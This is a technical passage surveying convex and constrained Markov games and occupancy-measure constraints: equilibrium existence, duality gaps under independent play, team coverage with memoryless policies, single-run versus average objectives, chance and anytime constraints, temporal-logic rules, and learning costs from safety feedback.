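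*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives a simpler proof that an equilibrium exists. Suppose every player takes a small step in the direction that raises its utility fastest, then moves to the nearest valid policy. This rule maps the set of joint policies continuously into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some joint policy unchanged. At that joint policy, no player can gain by changing its own policy slightly. Because utility is concave in occupancy, no large change helps either, so the joint policy is an equilibrium. The proof assumes that every state is visited under every policy.

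Barakat and colleagues also let a player's utility depend on the other players' occupancy measures. For example, a patrol team may want its members' average occupancy to match a target. This adds less generality than they suggest, because all players share the same state, so player i's occupancy measure and the others' policies already determine the others' occupancy measures.

They also state that at least one equilibrium is an equilibrium from every starting state. This is true of ordinary Markov games but not of all concave utilities, even with one player. Suppose the agent in the two-station example wants d(L) to be as close as possible to 0.2. If it starts at the hub, its best policy is p = 0.42. If it starts at L, the start alone contributes half of the 0.2, and its best policy is p = 0.23, so no stationary policy is best from both states.

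### Finding an equilibrium

Convex Markov games include ordinary Markov games, so finding an equilibrium in them is also PPAD-hard. Gemp and colleagues propose a practical method that is not guaranteed to find one. It minimises an upper bound on the deviation gain, because computing the gain itself requires solving a convex program for every player.

The bound holds because a concave function never rises above its tangent, so the gain from moving to another table is at most the slope in that direction times the distance. Only directions that respect the flow constraints matter, so the method projects the gradient of player i's utility onto those directions to get gᵢ. Two occupancy tables are never more than √2 apart, so player i can gain at most √2 ‖gᵢ‖.

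This bound can be loose when a player's best table contains zeros. The gradient may then favour reducing an entry that is already zero, so gᵢ is large even though the player has nothing to gain. The method therefore adds an entropy bonus with a small weight τ, which pushes entries away from zero, and computes gᵢ for the utility with the bonus. The bound becomes

deviation gain of player i ≤ τ ln(|S| |Aᵢ|) + √2 ‖gᵢ‖,

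where |S| and |Aᵢ| are the numbers of states and of player i's actions. With four states, two actions and τ = 0.01, the first term is 0.02. The algorithm adjusts all the policies by gradient descent to reduce Σ ‖gᵢ‖², and it lowers τ along the way.

If τ and the projected gradients are close to zero, the players are close to an equilibrium. But the loss is not convex in the policies, so gradient descent can get stuck before reaching that point. Related methods for other games start at the joint policy with the most entropy and follow a path of equilibria as the bonus shrinks. In those games, everyone starts by acting uniformly at random. Finding the starting point in a convex Markov game is difficult, because the players need to maximise the entropy of their occupancy measures and the joint set is not convex. In one test, two agents had to pass through a doorway to reach a shared goal. The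 method ended with a deviation gain of 1.7, about 7% of each agent's utility.

The method also requires the transition probabilities. Barakat and colleagues propose a method that learns from samples instead. In each round, the players run their policies, estimate their occupancy measures and share the estimates. Each player then treats the slope of its utility as a reward and takes a small step to improve its policy.

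They prove that this works in potential games, where a single function, the potential, changes by the same amount as a player's utility whenever that player alone changes policy. A team with a common goal is the simplest example. With exact gradients, the average deviation gain over the rounds falls below ε after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ with a simulator that can start from any state and as 1/ε⁵ without one, so halving ε takes about 16 or 32 times as many samples. The bound on rounds depends on the sum of the players' action counts instead of the number of joint actions. For ten players with four actions each, that is 40 instead of about a million.

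### Dilemmas, concerts and a warehouse

Gemp and colleagues also used visit preferences to guide players towards better equilibria. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.67 and mutual defection gives each 0.33. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets 0. The state records the previous round's actions. An entropy bonus on occupancy makes the players visit every state, including mutual cooperation, and some cooperation remained as the bonus shrank. After a round of mutual cooperation, each player cooperated again with probability 0.73. The players received 0.47 each, while two of the methods used for comparison led to permanent defection.

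The fairness test used a repeated game in which two players choose each day between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If they attend the same concert, the one who prefers it earns 3 and the other earns 2. If they attend different concerts, both earn nothing. Each player's utility also includes a penalty equal to the square of the difference between their time together at Bach and their time together at Stravinsky.

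In all ten runs, each player learned to choose its favourite 60% of the time, whatever had happened the day before. The deviation gain was at most 0.000025, and attendance at the two concerts was almost exactly equal. But the players are together at Bach on only 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of days, at Stravinsky on another 24%, and apart on 52%. Each earns 0.24 × 3 + 0.24 × 2 = 1.2 a day. If they followed a shared coin toss, they would never be apart, and each would average 2.5.

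The game is also in equilibrium without the penalty when each player chooses its favourite 60% of the time. If the other player chooses Bach 40% of the time, a Bach lover earns an average of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 by going to Bach and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 by going to Stravinsky. The squared penalty has zero slope at equal attendance, so it leaves this equilibrium in place.

The players could do better even without a shared coin, because they know what happened the day before. They could go to Stravinsky after a day together at Bach, and to Bach after any other day. This is also an equilibrium, since a player who breaks the pattern loses a day's earnings and gains too little later to offset this. Each player would earn about 2.5 a day, with almost equal attendance. The method found a fair equilibrium but missed another that was nearly as fair and gave the players twice the earnings.

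The safety test simulated two robots that pick up packages at a central point and deliver them. Moving fast is dangerous when both are at the pickup point. Each robot received a penalty of 100 times the amount by which its occupancy of "both at the pickup point, moving fast" exceeded 0.1. The penalty reduced how often the robots moved fast when both were there from 69% to 42% of the time, and they still always moved fast everywhere else. The deviation gain was at most 0.001 without the penalty and 0.034 with it.

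The threshold of 0.1 is a share of all time, but 69% and 42% are shares of the choices made when both robots are at the pickup point. So the robots stay below the threshold only if they are there together at most 24% of the time (0.1/0.42).

### Hard limits for each player

In a constrained Markov game, each player has fixed limits on its expected costs, such as its occupancy of certain states. It can't exceed these limits for a higher reward, as it could under a penalty. At an equilibrium, the players' independent policies meet everyone's limits, and no player can gain by switching to another policy that meets its own limits.

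*Constrained Markov Games* (Altman and Shwartz, 2000) was the first paper to study such games with finitely many states and actions. The proof that an equilibrium exists also uses occupancy measures, as *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2021) explains. Once the other players have fixed their policies, a player can find its best response by solving a linear program. The proof maps every combination of the players' occupancy measures to their best responses and shows that, in some combination, each player's measure is a best response to the others'.

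However, the other players' policies determine which policies a player can use, and may leave it with none. Suppose robot 1 must spend at least a tenth of its time charging, and robot 2 earns a point whenever it goes to the charger, even if the robots jam. Robot 2 then always goes, so robot 1 can never charge. The game therefore has no equilibrium, although both robots could meet their limits if robot 2 sometimes waited.

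The existence theorem rules this out by assuming a strong form of the Slater condition, which requires each player to have a policy that meets its limits with room to spare, whatever the others do. The proof fails if the set of permitted policies changes abruptly, and the extra room prevents that. Suppose robot 1 must never jam. It may go as often as it likes if robot 2 never goes, but it must always wait if robot 2 goes with even a tiny probability. Robot 1 can always comply, but without room to spare, and its permitted policies shrink abruptly from all of them to just one.

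The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose each robot in the original charger game must spend at least a tenth of its time charging. Neither can if the other always goes, so the condition fails. But both robots going half the time is still an equilibrium, and it gives each 0.118.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2021) later extended the existence result to games with a continuum of states, provided that rewards and transition probabilities are sums of separate terms for each player. Their 2023 paper, *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games*, drops that requirement and covers undiscounted games that are certain to end.

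### Individual and shared limits

An individual limit restricts one player's costs, and only that player must respect it. A shared limit restricts a total that several players contribute to, and no player may choose a policy that would break it.

In the original charger game, no stationary equilibrium kept charging to 0.2 of the time, because at least one robot would gain by going more often. If the robots themselves must obey the limit, they cannot go more often when that would exceed it, and new equilibria appear. In one, robot 1 goes with probability 0.42 and robot 2 never goes. Robot 2 would like to charge, but robot 1 has used up the allowance. In another, each robot goes with probability 0.30. If each robot instead has its own limit of 0.1, the only stationary equilibrium is the equal one. A designer can therefore get a fair split by dividing the allowance in advance.

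Learning under a shared limit is easier when the players don't affect each other's movements. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) studies two players with opposed interests, each with its own states and transition probabilities, with a shared limit on the sum of their costs. Each player's occupancy measure depends only on its own policy, so any valid measure for one player can be paired with any valid measure for the other, and the limit is linear in the two measures.

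The players start without knowing the transition probabilities, and the rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. Ding and colleagues prove that the regret and the total constraint violation each grow at most in proportion to √T over T episodes. Regret measures lost performance relative to an equilibrium. Their averages per episode are therefore at most proportional to 1/√T. The violation is soft, meaning that safe episodes can offset unsafe ones.

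### When prices fail

For a single agent, strong duality guarantees that replacing a constraint with a suitably weighted penalty gives the same best value. With several independent players, this can fail even if they all share the same objective.

Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, give an example with one state. Two players each choose action 1 or 2 and receive the same reward, which is 3 if both choose 1, 4 if both choose 2, and 2 if they choose differently. There is also a cost of 1 if both choose 2, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.5.

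| Behaviour | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both always choose 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Each independently chooses 2 with probability 0.71 | 3.09 | 0.5 |
| A shared coin picks 1 or 2 for both | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Both always choose 2 | 4 | 1 |

Independent players can achieve at most 3.09 within the limit. The Lagrangian's maximum is lowest at the multiplier λ = 1, where it is 3.5, so the duality gap is 0.41. At this λ, always choosing 1 and always choosing 2 are equally good, so a learner may return the second policy, which breaks the limit.

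Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain when this happens in a team. For any fixed Lagrange multipliers, some deterministic joint policy is optimal, as for a single agent, and the players can follow it independently because it involves no randomness. The lowest maximum across multipliers is therefore the same whether or not the players can coordinate their random choices, and it equals the best return a coordinated team can earn within the limits. The gap is positive exactly when every joint policy that achieves this return within the limits needs coordination.

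In terms of occupancy, independence adds a quadratic equation for every player i, state s and joint action a:

x(s,a) d(s) = x(s,aᵢ) x(s,a₋ᵢ),

where the terms on the right are the occupancies of player i's action and of the others' actions. These equations make the problem non-convex, and Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for problems of this kind. Their bound on constraint violation for the Lagrangian method includes a term proportional to the duality gap, which does not shrink with more training. They also propose a method that avoids prices, but its bound contains a different error that may not shrink. Each method fails on some problem that the other solves.

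Alatur and colleagues suggest letting players improve one at a time, starting from a joint policy that meets the limits. In each round, every player calculates its best response within the limits, and only the player with the most to gain switches. In a potential game, each switch raises the potential, so the process must eventually stop near an equilibrium. If the model is known, every joint policy along the way meets the limits. But the equilibrium may not be the best one. If both players in the example start with action 1, neither gains by switching alone, so they stay at 3.

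In 2025, Feng, Dorothy and Fu returned to Lagrange multipliers in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*. They state that strong duality holds in potential games if every player can meet the shared limit with room to spare, whatever the others do. But the example from Alatur and colleagues has a duality gap even though it satisfies this condition, since either player can bring the cost to zero by choosing action 1. The proof assumes that the distributions over histories that the policies can produce form a convex set, which is true when players can coordinate their random choices but not when they act independently.

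The error also affects the algorithm's guarantee. In each round, the algorithm finds an equilibrium at the current price and adjusts the price. In the example, it can end up alternating between "both choose 1" and "both choose 2". It finally returns the policy from a round drawn at random. The average cost is 0.5, which meets the limit, but half of the policies it might return have a cost of 1. The expected excess over the limit therefore stays near 0.25, whereas it should shrink towards the error in the equilibrium step under the theorem.

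Players who can count rounds can use the alternation instead of a shared coin. If both choose 1 in odd rounds and 2 in even rounds, they average 3.5 at a cost of 0.5. *The Lagrangian Method For Solving Constrained Markov Games* takes a related approach, in which the solutions to a sequence of penalised games together form a Nash solution that changes over time.

### Teams that share the visits

Coordination is also a problem when a team shares a visit requirement. Jonáš and colleagues consider technicians who maintain a set of devices. At least one technician must be at each device for a given share of the time, and a second technician at the same device adds nothing. Deciding whether a team can meet such requirements takes polynomial time for one agent but is NP-hard for two agents with memoryless policies, even if moves are deterministic and every location can be reached from every other.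 For teams of any size with unlimited memory, the problem is PSPACE-hard when requirements may apply to groups of locations, which is thought to be harder still.

One example has two vertices. An agent at v₁ can stay or move to v₂, and an agent at v₂ must return to v₁. If two agents start at different vertices and move at every step, they keep swapping places, so both vertices always have a visitor.

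Now suppose each agent uses a full memoryless policy, which gives every available move a positive probability. Each agent sometimes stays at v₁, and this breaks the alternation. In the long run, the agents' positions are independent, and each agent is at v₂ at most half the time. The share of time in which at least one of them is at v₂ is therefore at most

1 − (1 − ½)(1 − ½) = 0.75.

Making the probability of staying very small doesn't help. At a probability of 0.01, each agent spends 49.7% of its time at v₂, almost the same as with no staying, but the team covers v₂ only 74.7% of the time instead of always. Small changes to these policies can greatly affect what a team covers even when they barely affect one agent's visit frequencies.

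Memory also matters more for teams than for single agents. Jonáš and colleagues give a three-vertex example in which two agents, each with one bit of memory, cover one vertex all the time and each of the other two half the time. Without memory, the team always misses at least one of these targets by at least 1/9. In another example, no fixed amount of memory lets the team get arbitrarily close to what it can achieve with unlimited memory.

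Even deciding whether a given set of memoryless policies always keeps a visitor at a particular vertex is coNP-hard. If six agents move around loops of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 steps, their combined pattern repeats only every 30,030 steps. Full memoryless policies avoid this problem when every vertex can be reached from every other, because all the agents then have the same period. Their coverage can be computed in polynomial time, so Jonáš and colleagues use them in their algorithm despite the limit of 0.75 in the two-vertex example.

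The algorithm adds agents one at a time. If the agents' positions are independent, the team's coverage of v is 1 − Π(1 − dᵢ(v)), where dᵢ(v) is the share of time that agent i spends there. This is linear in the new agent's table when the others are fixed, though not in all the tables together. The algorithm can therefore find each new agent's policy by solving linear programs whose size does not grow with the team.

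Jonáš and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,600 random problems with up to 400 vertices, comparing it with a simpler method that gives every agent the same policy. The algorithm needed an average of 10.4 agents to meet the requirements, while the simpler method needed 16.65. The algorithm needed fewer agents on 3,163 problems and more on 85, and no run took longer than 29 seconds. The optimal team sizes are too hard to compute, so the comparison does not show how many of the algorithm's agents were unnecessary.

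## Does a limit on average visits protect a single run?

A limit on occupancy controls an average over all the runs a policy could produce, but many machines get only one run. In the two-station example, an agent can split its visits between L and R in three ways that have similar averages but produce very different individual runs. It can toss a coin once and always go to the station chosen, toss a coin on every trip, or alternate strictly, starting with L.

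| Behaviour | Average d(L), d(R) | Gap in visits after 20 trips of one run |
|---|---|---|
| One toss at the start | 0.237, 0.237 | Always 20 |
| A toss on every trip | 0.237, 0.237 | Typically about 4.5 |
| Strict alternation | 0.262, 0.212 | Always 0 |

The 4.5 is the standard deviation of the gap, √20. The first two behaviours meet the fairness rule d(L) = d(R) exactly, and they have the same table, so no constraint on occupancy can distinguish them. APPROPO's mixtures of policies can behave like the single toss. Of the three, only strict alternation balances the visits in every run, but it breaks the rule because of discounting, as described earlier.

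### Late harm

At γ = 0.99, a visit at step 500 counts 0.0066 times as much as a visit at the start, and all the steps from 500 onwards make up only 0.66% of the discounted time. An agent that first enters an undesired state at step 500 and never leaves therefore satisfies a limit of 0.01 on the share of discounted time spent in that state.

Giving late visits so little weight is reasonable if the run really has a 1% chance of ending after each step, since few runs would last that long. But that assumption is wrong for a machine that should work for years. Raising γ to 0.999 only moves the problem later, because a visit at step 5,000 then has about the same tiny weight.

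Long-run averages don't discount late steps, but they exclude time in states that the agent eventually leaves for good, even if it spends a million steps there. A finite horizon gives every step up to T the same weight, which suits a shift or a service interval. It requires a separate occupancy table for each step, so a 500-step problem has 500 times as many unknowns as a problem with a single table. It also doesn't cover what happens after T, so the designer may need to add a penalty for ending the run in a bad position, such as at the edge of a stairwell.

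### The average run and the average of the runs

The table of shares in one run is written d̂, and the occupancy measure is its average over runs, E[d̂]. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials*, compare two ways of scoring a policy with a function F of these shares. The usual method applies F to the occupancy measure, which gives F(E[d̂]). Their finite-trials objective applies F to d̂ₙ, the combined table of n runs, and then averages the scores, which gives E[F(d̂ₙ)].

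When F is linear, as with ordinary reward, the two are equal for any n. When F is concave, as with entropy, Jensen's inequality gives

F(E[d̂ₙ]) ≥ E[F(d̂ₙ)],

so scoring the average run flatters the policy. The order of two policies can also change. Suppose the designer of the two stations subtracts the squared gap (d(L) − d(R))² as a penalty for unfairness.

| Behaviour | Penalty on the average run | Average penalty on a run |
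|---|---|---|
| One toss at the start | 0 | 0.224 |
| A toss on every trip | 0 | 0.024 |
| Strict alternation | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Always go to the station that is behind | 0 | 0 |

Strict alternation has the worst score on the average run but easily beats both coin tosses on actual runs. In the last row, the agent compares the stations' discounted totals so far, so it visits L, R, R, L, R, L, L, R and so on. The gap shrinks to zero in every run. No stationary policy can do better than 0.024.

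Mutti and colleagues list linearly constrained problems among those where the number of runs makes no difference. But their proof applies the limit to expected occupancy in both versions of the problem. If each run must meet the limit on its own, the two versions differ, as the single coin toss shows.

They also bound the loss from using the policy that is best for the average run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss over n runs is at most

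4LT √(2S ln(4T/δ)/n),

where S is the number of states, T is the number of steps in a run and L measures how fast F can change. This shrinks as 1/√n, but for small n it gives no information. With three states, six steps and δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds 2L, the largest loss possible, until n reaches about 5,300.

### When a long run evens out

It might seem that one very long run is as good as many short ones, and Mutti and colleagues had suggested as much. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, show that this depends on how we count visits. (They credit Derman's 1970 book with first noticing that scoring actual runs differs from scoring the average run.)

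With discounting, the difference between a single run and the average generally remains however long the run lasts. At γ = 0.9, the first trip alone accounts for 19% of all the discounted time at the two stations. If the agent tosses a coin on every trip, the later tosses are independent of the first, so they almost always leave some imbalance. With long-run averages, the difference disappears for stationary policies in unichain problems, because the frequencies in almost every run converge to the expected ones. An agent that tosses a coin on every trip will therefore split its visits equally in the long run. This result does not cover an agent that tosses only once, because it has to remember the outcome and so its policy is not stationary.

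If the agent can get stuck in one of several places, even a stationary policy can be one-sided in every run. Santos and colleagues give a three-state example in which the agent chooses once between two states and stays in the one it chose. If it chooses at random with equal chances, the squares of its long-run shares of time in each state sum to 0.5 when the shares are first averaged over runs, but to 1 in every actual run. When they added a little noise, so that the agent could get from any state to any other, this difference disappeared for long-run averages but not under discounting. However, a little noise takes many steps to even out a run. An agent with a 0.1% chance of leaving at each step stays about 1,000 steps at a time, so a run of a few hundred steps will usually still be one-sided.

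### Why one run may need memory

Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, describe an agent that starts between two rooms with just enough steps to explore both. When it returns to the middle after the first room, it needs to know which room it has already seen. Without memory, the best it can do is toss a coin each time. With a fair coin, it sees both rooms in half of all runs and misses one in the other half, although the paper describes the three outcomes (left twice, right twice, one of each) as equally likely. Exploring one room twice halves the number of states visited, which lowers the run's entropy by about ln 2 = 0.69. The average loss per run is therefore about 0.35, even though the agent visits both rooms equally on average.

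Mutti and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal for a single run of fixed length. A policy that depends only on the current state and the time may have to randomise, and it then generally scores worse. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) extends this to endless discounted runs. It shows that a policy that changes with time can beat every stationary one, and a policy that uses the whole history can beat both. In the two-station example, the agent only needs to track the time, because its moves always succeed and it can follow a fixed timetable. If "go to L" sometimes led to R, it would also have to remember where it had been.

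*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) compares the best policy for a single run with the best policy for the average across runs on three very small problems, using 1,000 runs.

- Exploration: the agent had six steps to cover three states evenly. The single-run policy spent two steps in each state every time, which gives the maximum entropy, ln 3 = 1.10. The other policy randomised in all three states and sometimes fell short.
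- Imitation: over 12 steps, the agent had to copy an expert who spent a third of the time in one state and two thirds in another. The single-run policy matched this exactly in every run, with four steps in one state and eight in the other. The other policy sometimes missed.
- Investment: over five steps, the agent chose between a safe asset and a risky one and was judged on its worst 40% of outcomes. The single-run policy did significantly better because it could react to its gains and losses so far.

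The problems were deliberately simple, so they establish that the loss exists without showing how large it is in realistic tasks.

Finding the best policy for one run is NP-hard. The direct method treats every possible history as a state. With three states and two actions, there are about two billion (6¹²) histories of 12 steps. If all steps count equally, the agent can remember how often it has visited each state and ignore the order. There are only 91 possible sets of counts after 12 steps in three states, though this number still grows quickly as states are added.

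Discounting makes the order of visits matter. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also adds the occupancy so far to the state, and notes that each enlarged state corresponds to an entire history. Santos and colleagues plan one step at a time rather than computing a complete policy. Their planner simulates possible futures from the current position, takes the most promising action, and then searches again. With enough simulations, it finds the best action. Looking only H steps ahead adds an error of at most 8Lγᴴ, which is about 0.0002L at γ = 0.9 and H = 100.

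### Capping the probability of a violation

An average limit does give a single run some protection. A run's share of time in the undesired states U cannot be negative, so Markov's inequality gives

P(a run's share is at least k) ≤ d(U)/k.

Under the rule d(L) ≤ 0.1, at most a quarter of runs can have a share of 0.4 or more. This bound can't be improved in general. If an agent decides once per run whether to always go to L, and has a 21% chance of doing so, it meets the rule on average, but 21% of its runs have the maximum share of 0.474.

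A chance constraint directly limits the probability of a bad run. In this example, each run has 20 trips, without discounting, and is bad if it includes more than six visits to L. As before, a step at L earns 3 and a step at R earns 1.

| Behaviour | Average visits to L | Bad runs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One toss at the start, 20% for L | 4 | 20% | 28 |
| A toss on every trip, 20% for L | 4 | 8.7% | 28 |
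| Four visits in every run | 4 | None | 28 |
| A toss on every trip, 17.7% for L | 3.5 | 5% | 27.1 |
| Six visits in 95% of runs, 20 in the rest | 6.7 | 5% | 33.4 |
| Six visits in every run | 6 | None | 32 |

The first three rows all meet an average limit of four visits and earn the same reward. If the designer instead uses a chance constraint that limits bad runs to 5%, the best policy is the one in the fifth row. Exactly 5% of its runs are bad, and those runs are as bad as possible because a chance constraint doesn't limit the size of a violation. A designer who cares about the size can add an average limit, or limit the conditional value at risk, which here is the average number of visits in the worst 5% of runs. That average is 20 in the fifth row and six in the last.

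Chance constraints still fit into the linear program if the state includes the number of visits so far. The designer adds a signal that equals 1 on the step when the count reaches seven and 0 on every other step, so its expected total is the probability that a run makes seven or more visits. The count takes eight values, from zero to seven or more, which makes the program about eight times larger. The extra bit that records whether an agent has ever entered U uses the same method.

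### Limits that hold in every run

Some limits must hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a robot's motor torque, which can damage the hardware if it is too high even once, and a drone's altitude, which must stay within a corridor. If such a limit concerns only the current state and action, the designer can delete the forbidden actions, as with an occupancy limit of zero.

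An anytime constraint applies to a running total. If cₜ is the cost at step t, B is the budget and H is the length of the run, the condition is

P(c₁ + … + cₕ ≤ B for every h from 1 to H) = 1.

Checking the total at every step matters when some costs are negative. For a robot that uses charge as it moves and regains it at a charger, the final total could be acceptable even though the battery would have run out on the way. If costs are never negative, checking the total at the end is enough.

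A budget reduces the agent's reward only slightly when moves are reliable, but noise can make the budget impossible to meet. For the two stations with reliable moves, a budget of one discounted visit to L per run allows almost exactly the same return as the average limit of 0.1. If "go to R" leads to L one time in ten, even an agent that always chooses "go to R" has a tiny chance of landing at L on all 20 trips, so no budget below 20 visits is feasible. The agent can still easily meet the 5% chance constraint, because more than six accidental visits happen in only 0.24% of runs.

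### Budgets in games

*Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024; revised March 2025) extends these budgets to Markov games, giving each player its own. A joint policy is an anytime-constrained equilibrium if it always keeps every player within budget and no player can gain by a deviation that also always keeps everyone within budget. The definition therefore excludes deviations that would push another player over budget, much like a shared limit. This makes it easier to prove that an equilibrium exists than under the individual average limits described earlier. If costs take finitely many values, a correlated equilibrium exists whenever some joint policy always keeps everyone within budget.

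Checking whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, even in a two-player zero-sum game with one state, two joint actions and whole-number costs. Suppose there is a list of jobs of different sizes, and each joint action assigns the next job to one of the players. If each player's budget is half the total size, a feasible policy must give both players the same total, and deciding whether such a split exists is a well-known NP-hard problem.

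The exact algorithm has three stages:

1. It adds every player's running total to the state.
2. It deletes every joint action that might break a budget at once or lead to a position from which a later violation may be unavoidable.
3. It works backwards from the last step and solves a linear program at each remaining position for a correlated equilibrium among the permitted actions.

The players need a shared source of recommendations, partly because the actions one player may take can depend on what the others choose. The equilibrium holds after every history that stays within the budgets, including histories that would never occur if the players followed it, so it can't depend on threats that nobody would carry out. The linear programs have no objective, so they return some equilibrium within the budgets, not necessarily the one with the fewest undesired visits.

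The running time is polynomial in the size of the game and the number of possible combinations of running totals. With three players, non-negative whole-number costs and budgets of 6, there are at most 7³ = 343 combinations. If costs are in hundredths, there can be as many as 601³, or about 217 million. In general, the number can grow exponentially with the number of digits in the costs and with the number of players.

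McMahan's approximate version rounds every cost down to a multiple of ε/H, so the true total can exceed the budget by at most ε. With H = 20 steps, budgets of 6 and ε = 0.6, the algorithm rounds to multiples of 0.03. Each player then has about 200 possible totals, so three players have about eight million combinations. For n players, the running time is guaranteed to be polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/εⁿ, provided that no single cost is vastly larger than the budget. Setting each budget ε lower prevents any overspending, but may leave no feasible policy.

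### When an average is the right thing to limit

A limit on average visits is suitable when every visit does the same amount of harm and the harms add up across runs. For example, if each trip over rough ground adds the same amount to a large fleet's shared repair bill, the owner doesn't care which vehicle makes the trip. An average is unsuitable if a part fails suddenly after a certain amount of use, because each vehicle then needs its own limit.

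A limit on average visits prevents congestion in a single run only if the vehicles also choose independently. If each of 2,000 vehicles has a 5% chance of being at a charging station, the station serves 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. If one shared signal sends all of them at once 5% of the time, the average is still 100, but the station is either empty or has 2,000 vehicles waiting.

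The harm from pollution that builds up over decades, such as carbon dioxide, depends mainly on the total released, so an average limit per vehicle works well for a large fleet. Later emissions should not be discounted, because a tonne released in year ten adds as much to the total as a tonne released today. A gas that is dangerous above a certain concentration needs a limit that applies at every moment, because a low yearly average does little to protect people who live near a single large leak.

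## What can a constraint on visits not express, and who decides which states it names?

An occupancy measure records only visits to the states that the designer has defined. Suppose the agent in the two-station example must never go to the same station twice in a row. The hub state doesn't record where the agent has just been, so no constraint on the existing table can express this rule. Requiring d(L) = d(R) isn't enough, because an agent that chooses a station by coin toss on every trip also satisfies it.

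The designer can fix this by adding memory to the state. Splitting the hub into three states (at the start, after L and after R) increases the number of states from three to five, and taking turns becomes two linear constraints:

x(hub after L, go to L) = 0 and x(hub after R, go to R) = 0.

### Rules about order

Velasquez, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications*, automate this for rules written in linear temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. A standard procedure translates the rule into an automaton, a machine that follows the run and changes its own state when a relevant event occurs. Pairing every state of the MDP with every state of the automaton gives a larger MDP, and constraints on its long-run occupancies can express order as well as frequency.

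One example is a 3 × 3 grid with home in one corner and a tool in the opposite corner. The top and bottom cells of the middle column are dangerous. A move goes in the chosen direction 80% of the time and to each side 10% of the time. The agent must not enter a dangerous cell until it has the tool, and it must spend at least 75% of its time at home in the long run.

The automaton has three states: no tool yet, tool fetched, and rule broken, so the larger MDP has 9 × 3 = 27 states. Three can never occur, because reaching the tool or a dangerous cell immediately ends the "no tool yet" stage. The time at home is the sum of the times spent in home's three copies, so the 75% rule is still linear. Velasquez and colleagues also want a deterministic policy that settles in a single group of cells, which requires whole-number unknowns. Their solution spends 76% of its time at home.

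However, this policy keeps the order rule on only some runs. The program requires only a positive share of time in states where the agent has kept the rule, so it allows policies that sometimes break it. No policy on this map can keep the rule every time, because the agent must cross the middle cell to reach the tool, and every move from there has at least a 20% chance of ending in danger. The best possible chance of keeping the rule is 80%. A designer can limit the risk directly with a linear constraint on the long-run share of time in the nine "rule broken" copies. That share equals the probability that a run breaks the rule, because the automaton never leaves "rule broken".

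The problem doesn't arise in the speed tests by Velasquez and colleagues, where moves always succeed and each policy produces only one run. The slowest kind of rule took an average of 2 seconds on 4 × 4 grids and 339 seconds on 16 × 16 grids, across 100 random problems per setting.

Some rules need far more memory. If a robot must inspect ten sites in any order before going home, the state must record which sites it has inspected. That takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memory values, so a 16 × 16 grid becomes an MDP with 262,144 states.

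### Unobserved and unlisted hazards

Memory helps only with events that the agent can observe. Suppose going to L is dangerous only when a technician is there, which happens on 10% of trips whatever the agent does. If the state doesn't include whether a technician is there, the only way to keep the occupancy of "at L with a technician" at or below 0.01 is to require d(L) ≤ 0.1, which gives a return of 6.74. If the agent can see whether a technician is there before setting out, it can go to L only when there isn't one and get a return of 13.3.

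An imperfect sensor can make a broken rule look satisfied. If a camera misses the technician one time in five and the agent goes to L whenever the camera shows nobody, the agent meets the technician on 2% of trips. The true occupancy is 0.0095, but the measured occupancy is zero.

The list of undesired states must also be complete, because a limit on one state can send the agent to another. Suppose a third station, M, pays 2 points and has a hazard the designer didn't think of. Without the limit, the agent always goes to L. Under d(L) ≤ 0.1, it goes to M on every trip that doesn't go to L, and d(M) rises from 0 to 0.374. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights.

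### Learning the costs from feedback

One reply is that people can recognise unsafe behaviour without listing it in advance. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, propose a method called RLSF, which assumes that the designer knows the reward and the cost limit but not the costs. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy.
2. The algorithm selects runs with enough states that have not appeared in earlier feedback. An evaluator labels each segment of these runs unsafe if it contains any unsafe state.
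3. Every state-action pair in a segment takes the segment's label, and a neural network learns to predict the labels. A pair costs 1 if the network considers it more likely to be unsafe than safe, and 0 otherwise.
4. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier improves the policy using the learned costs.

Labelling long segments makes safe states look unsafe. Under the policy with p = 0.211, 91% of runs with ten round trips include a visit to L. If the evaluator labels whole runs, the hub and R appear mostly in runs labelled unsafe, so the algorithm assigns them a cost too. If each segment is one round trip, R no longer gets a cost, but setting out from the hub for L still does, because it happens only in unsafe segments. Only labelling every step separately is guaranteed to remove such errors.

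These errors make the agent too cautious. Chirra and colleagues prove that if the labels are correct and there is feedback on every state, a policy that meets the limit under the learned costs also meets it under the true costs.

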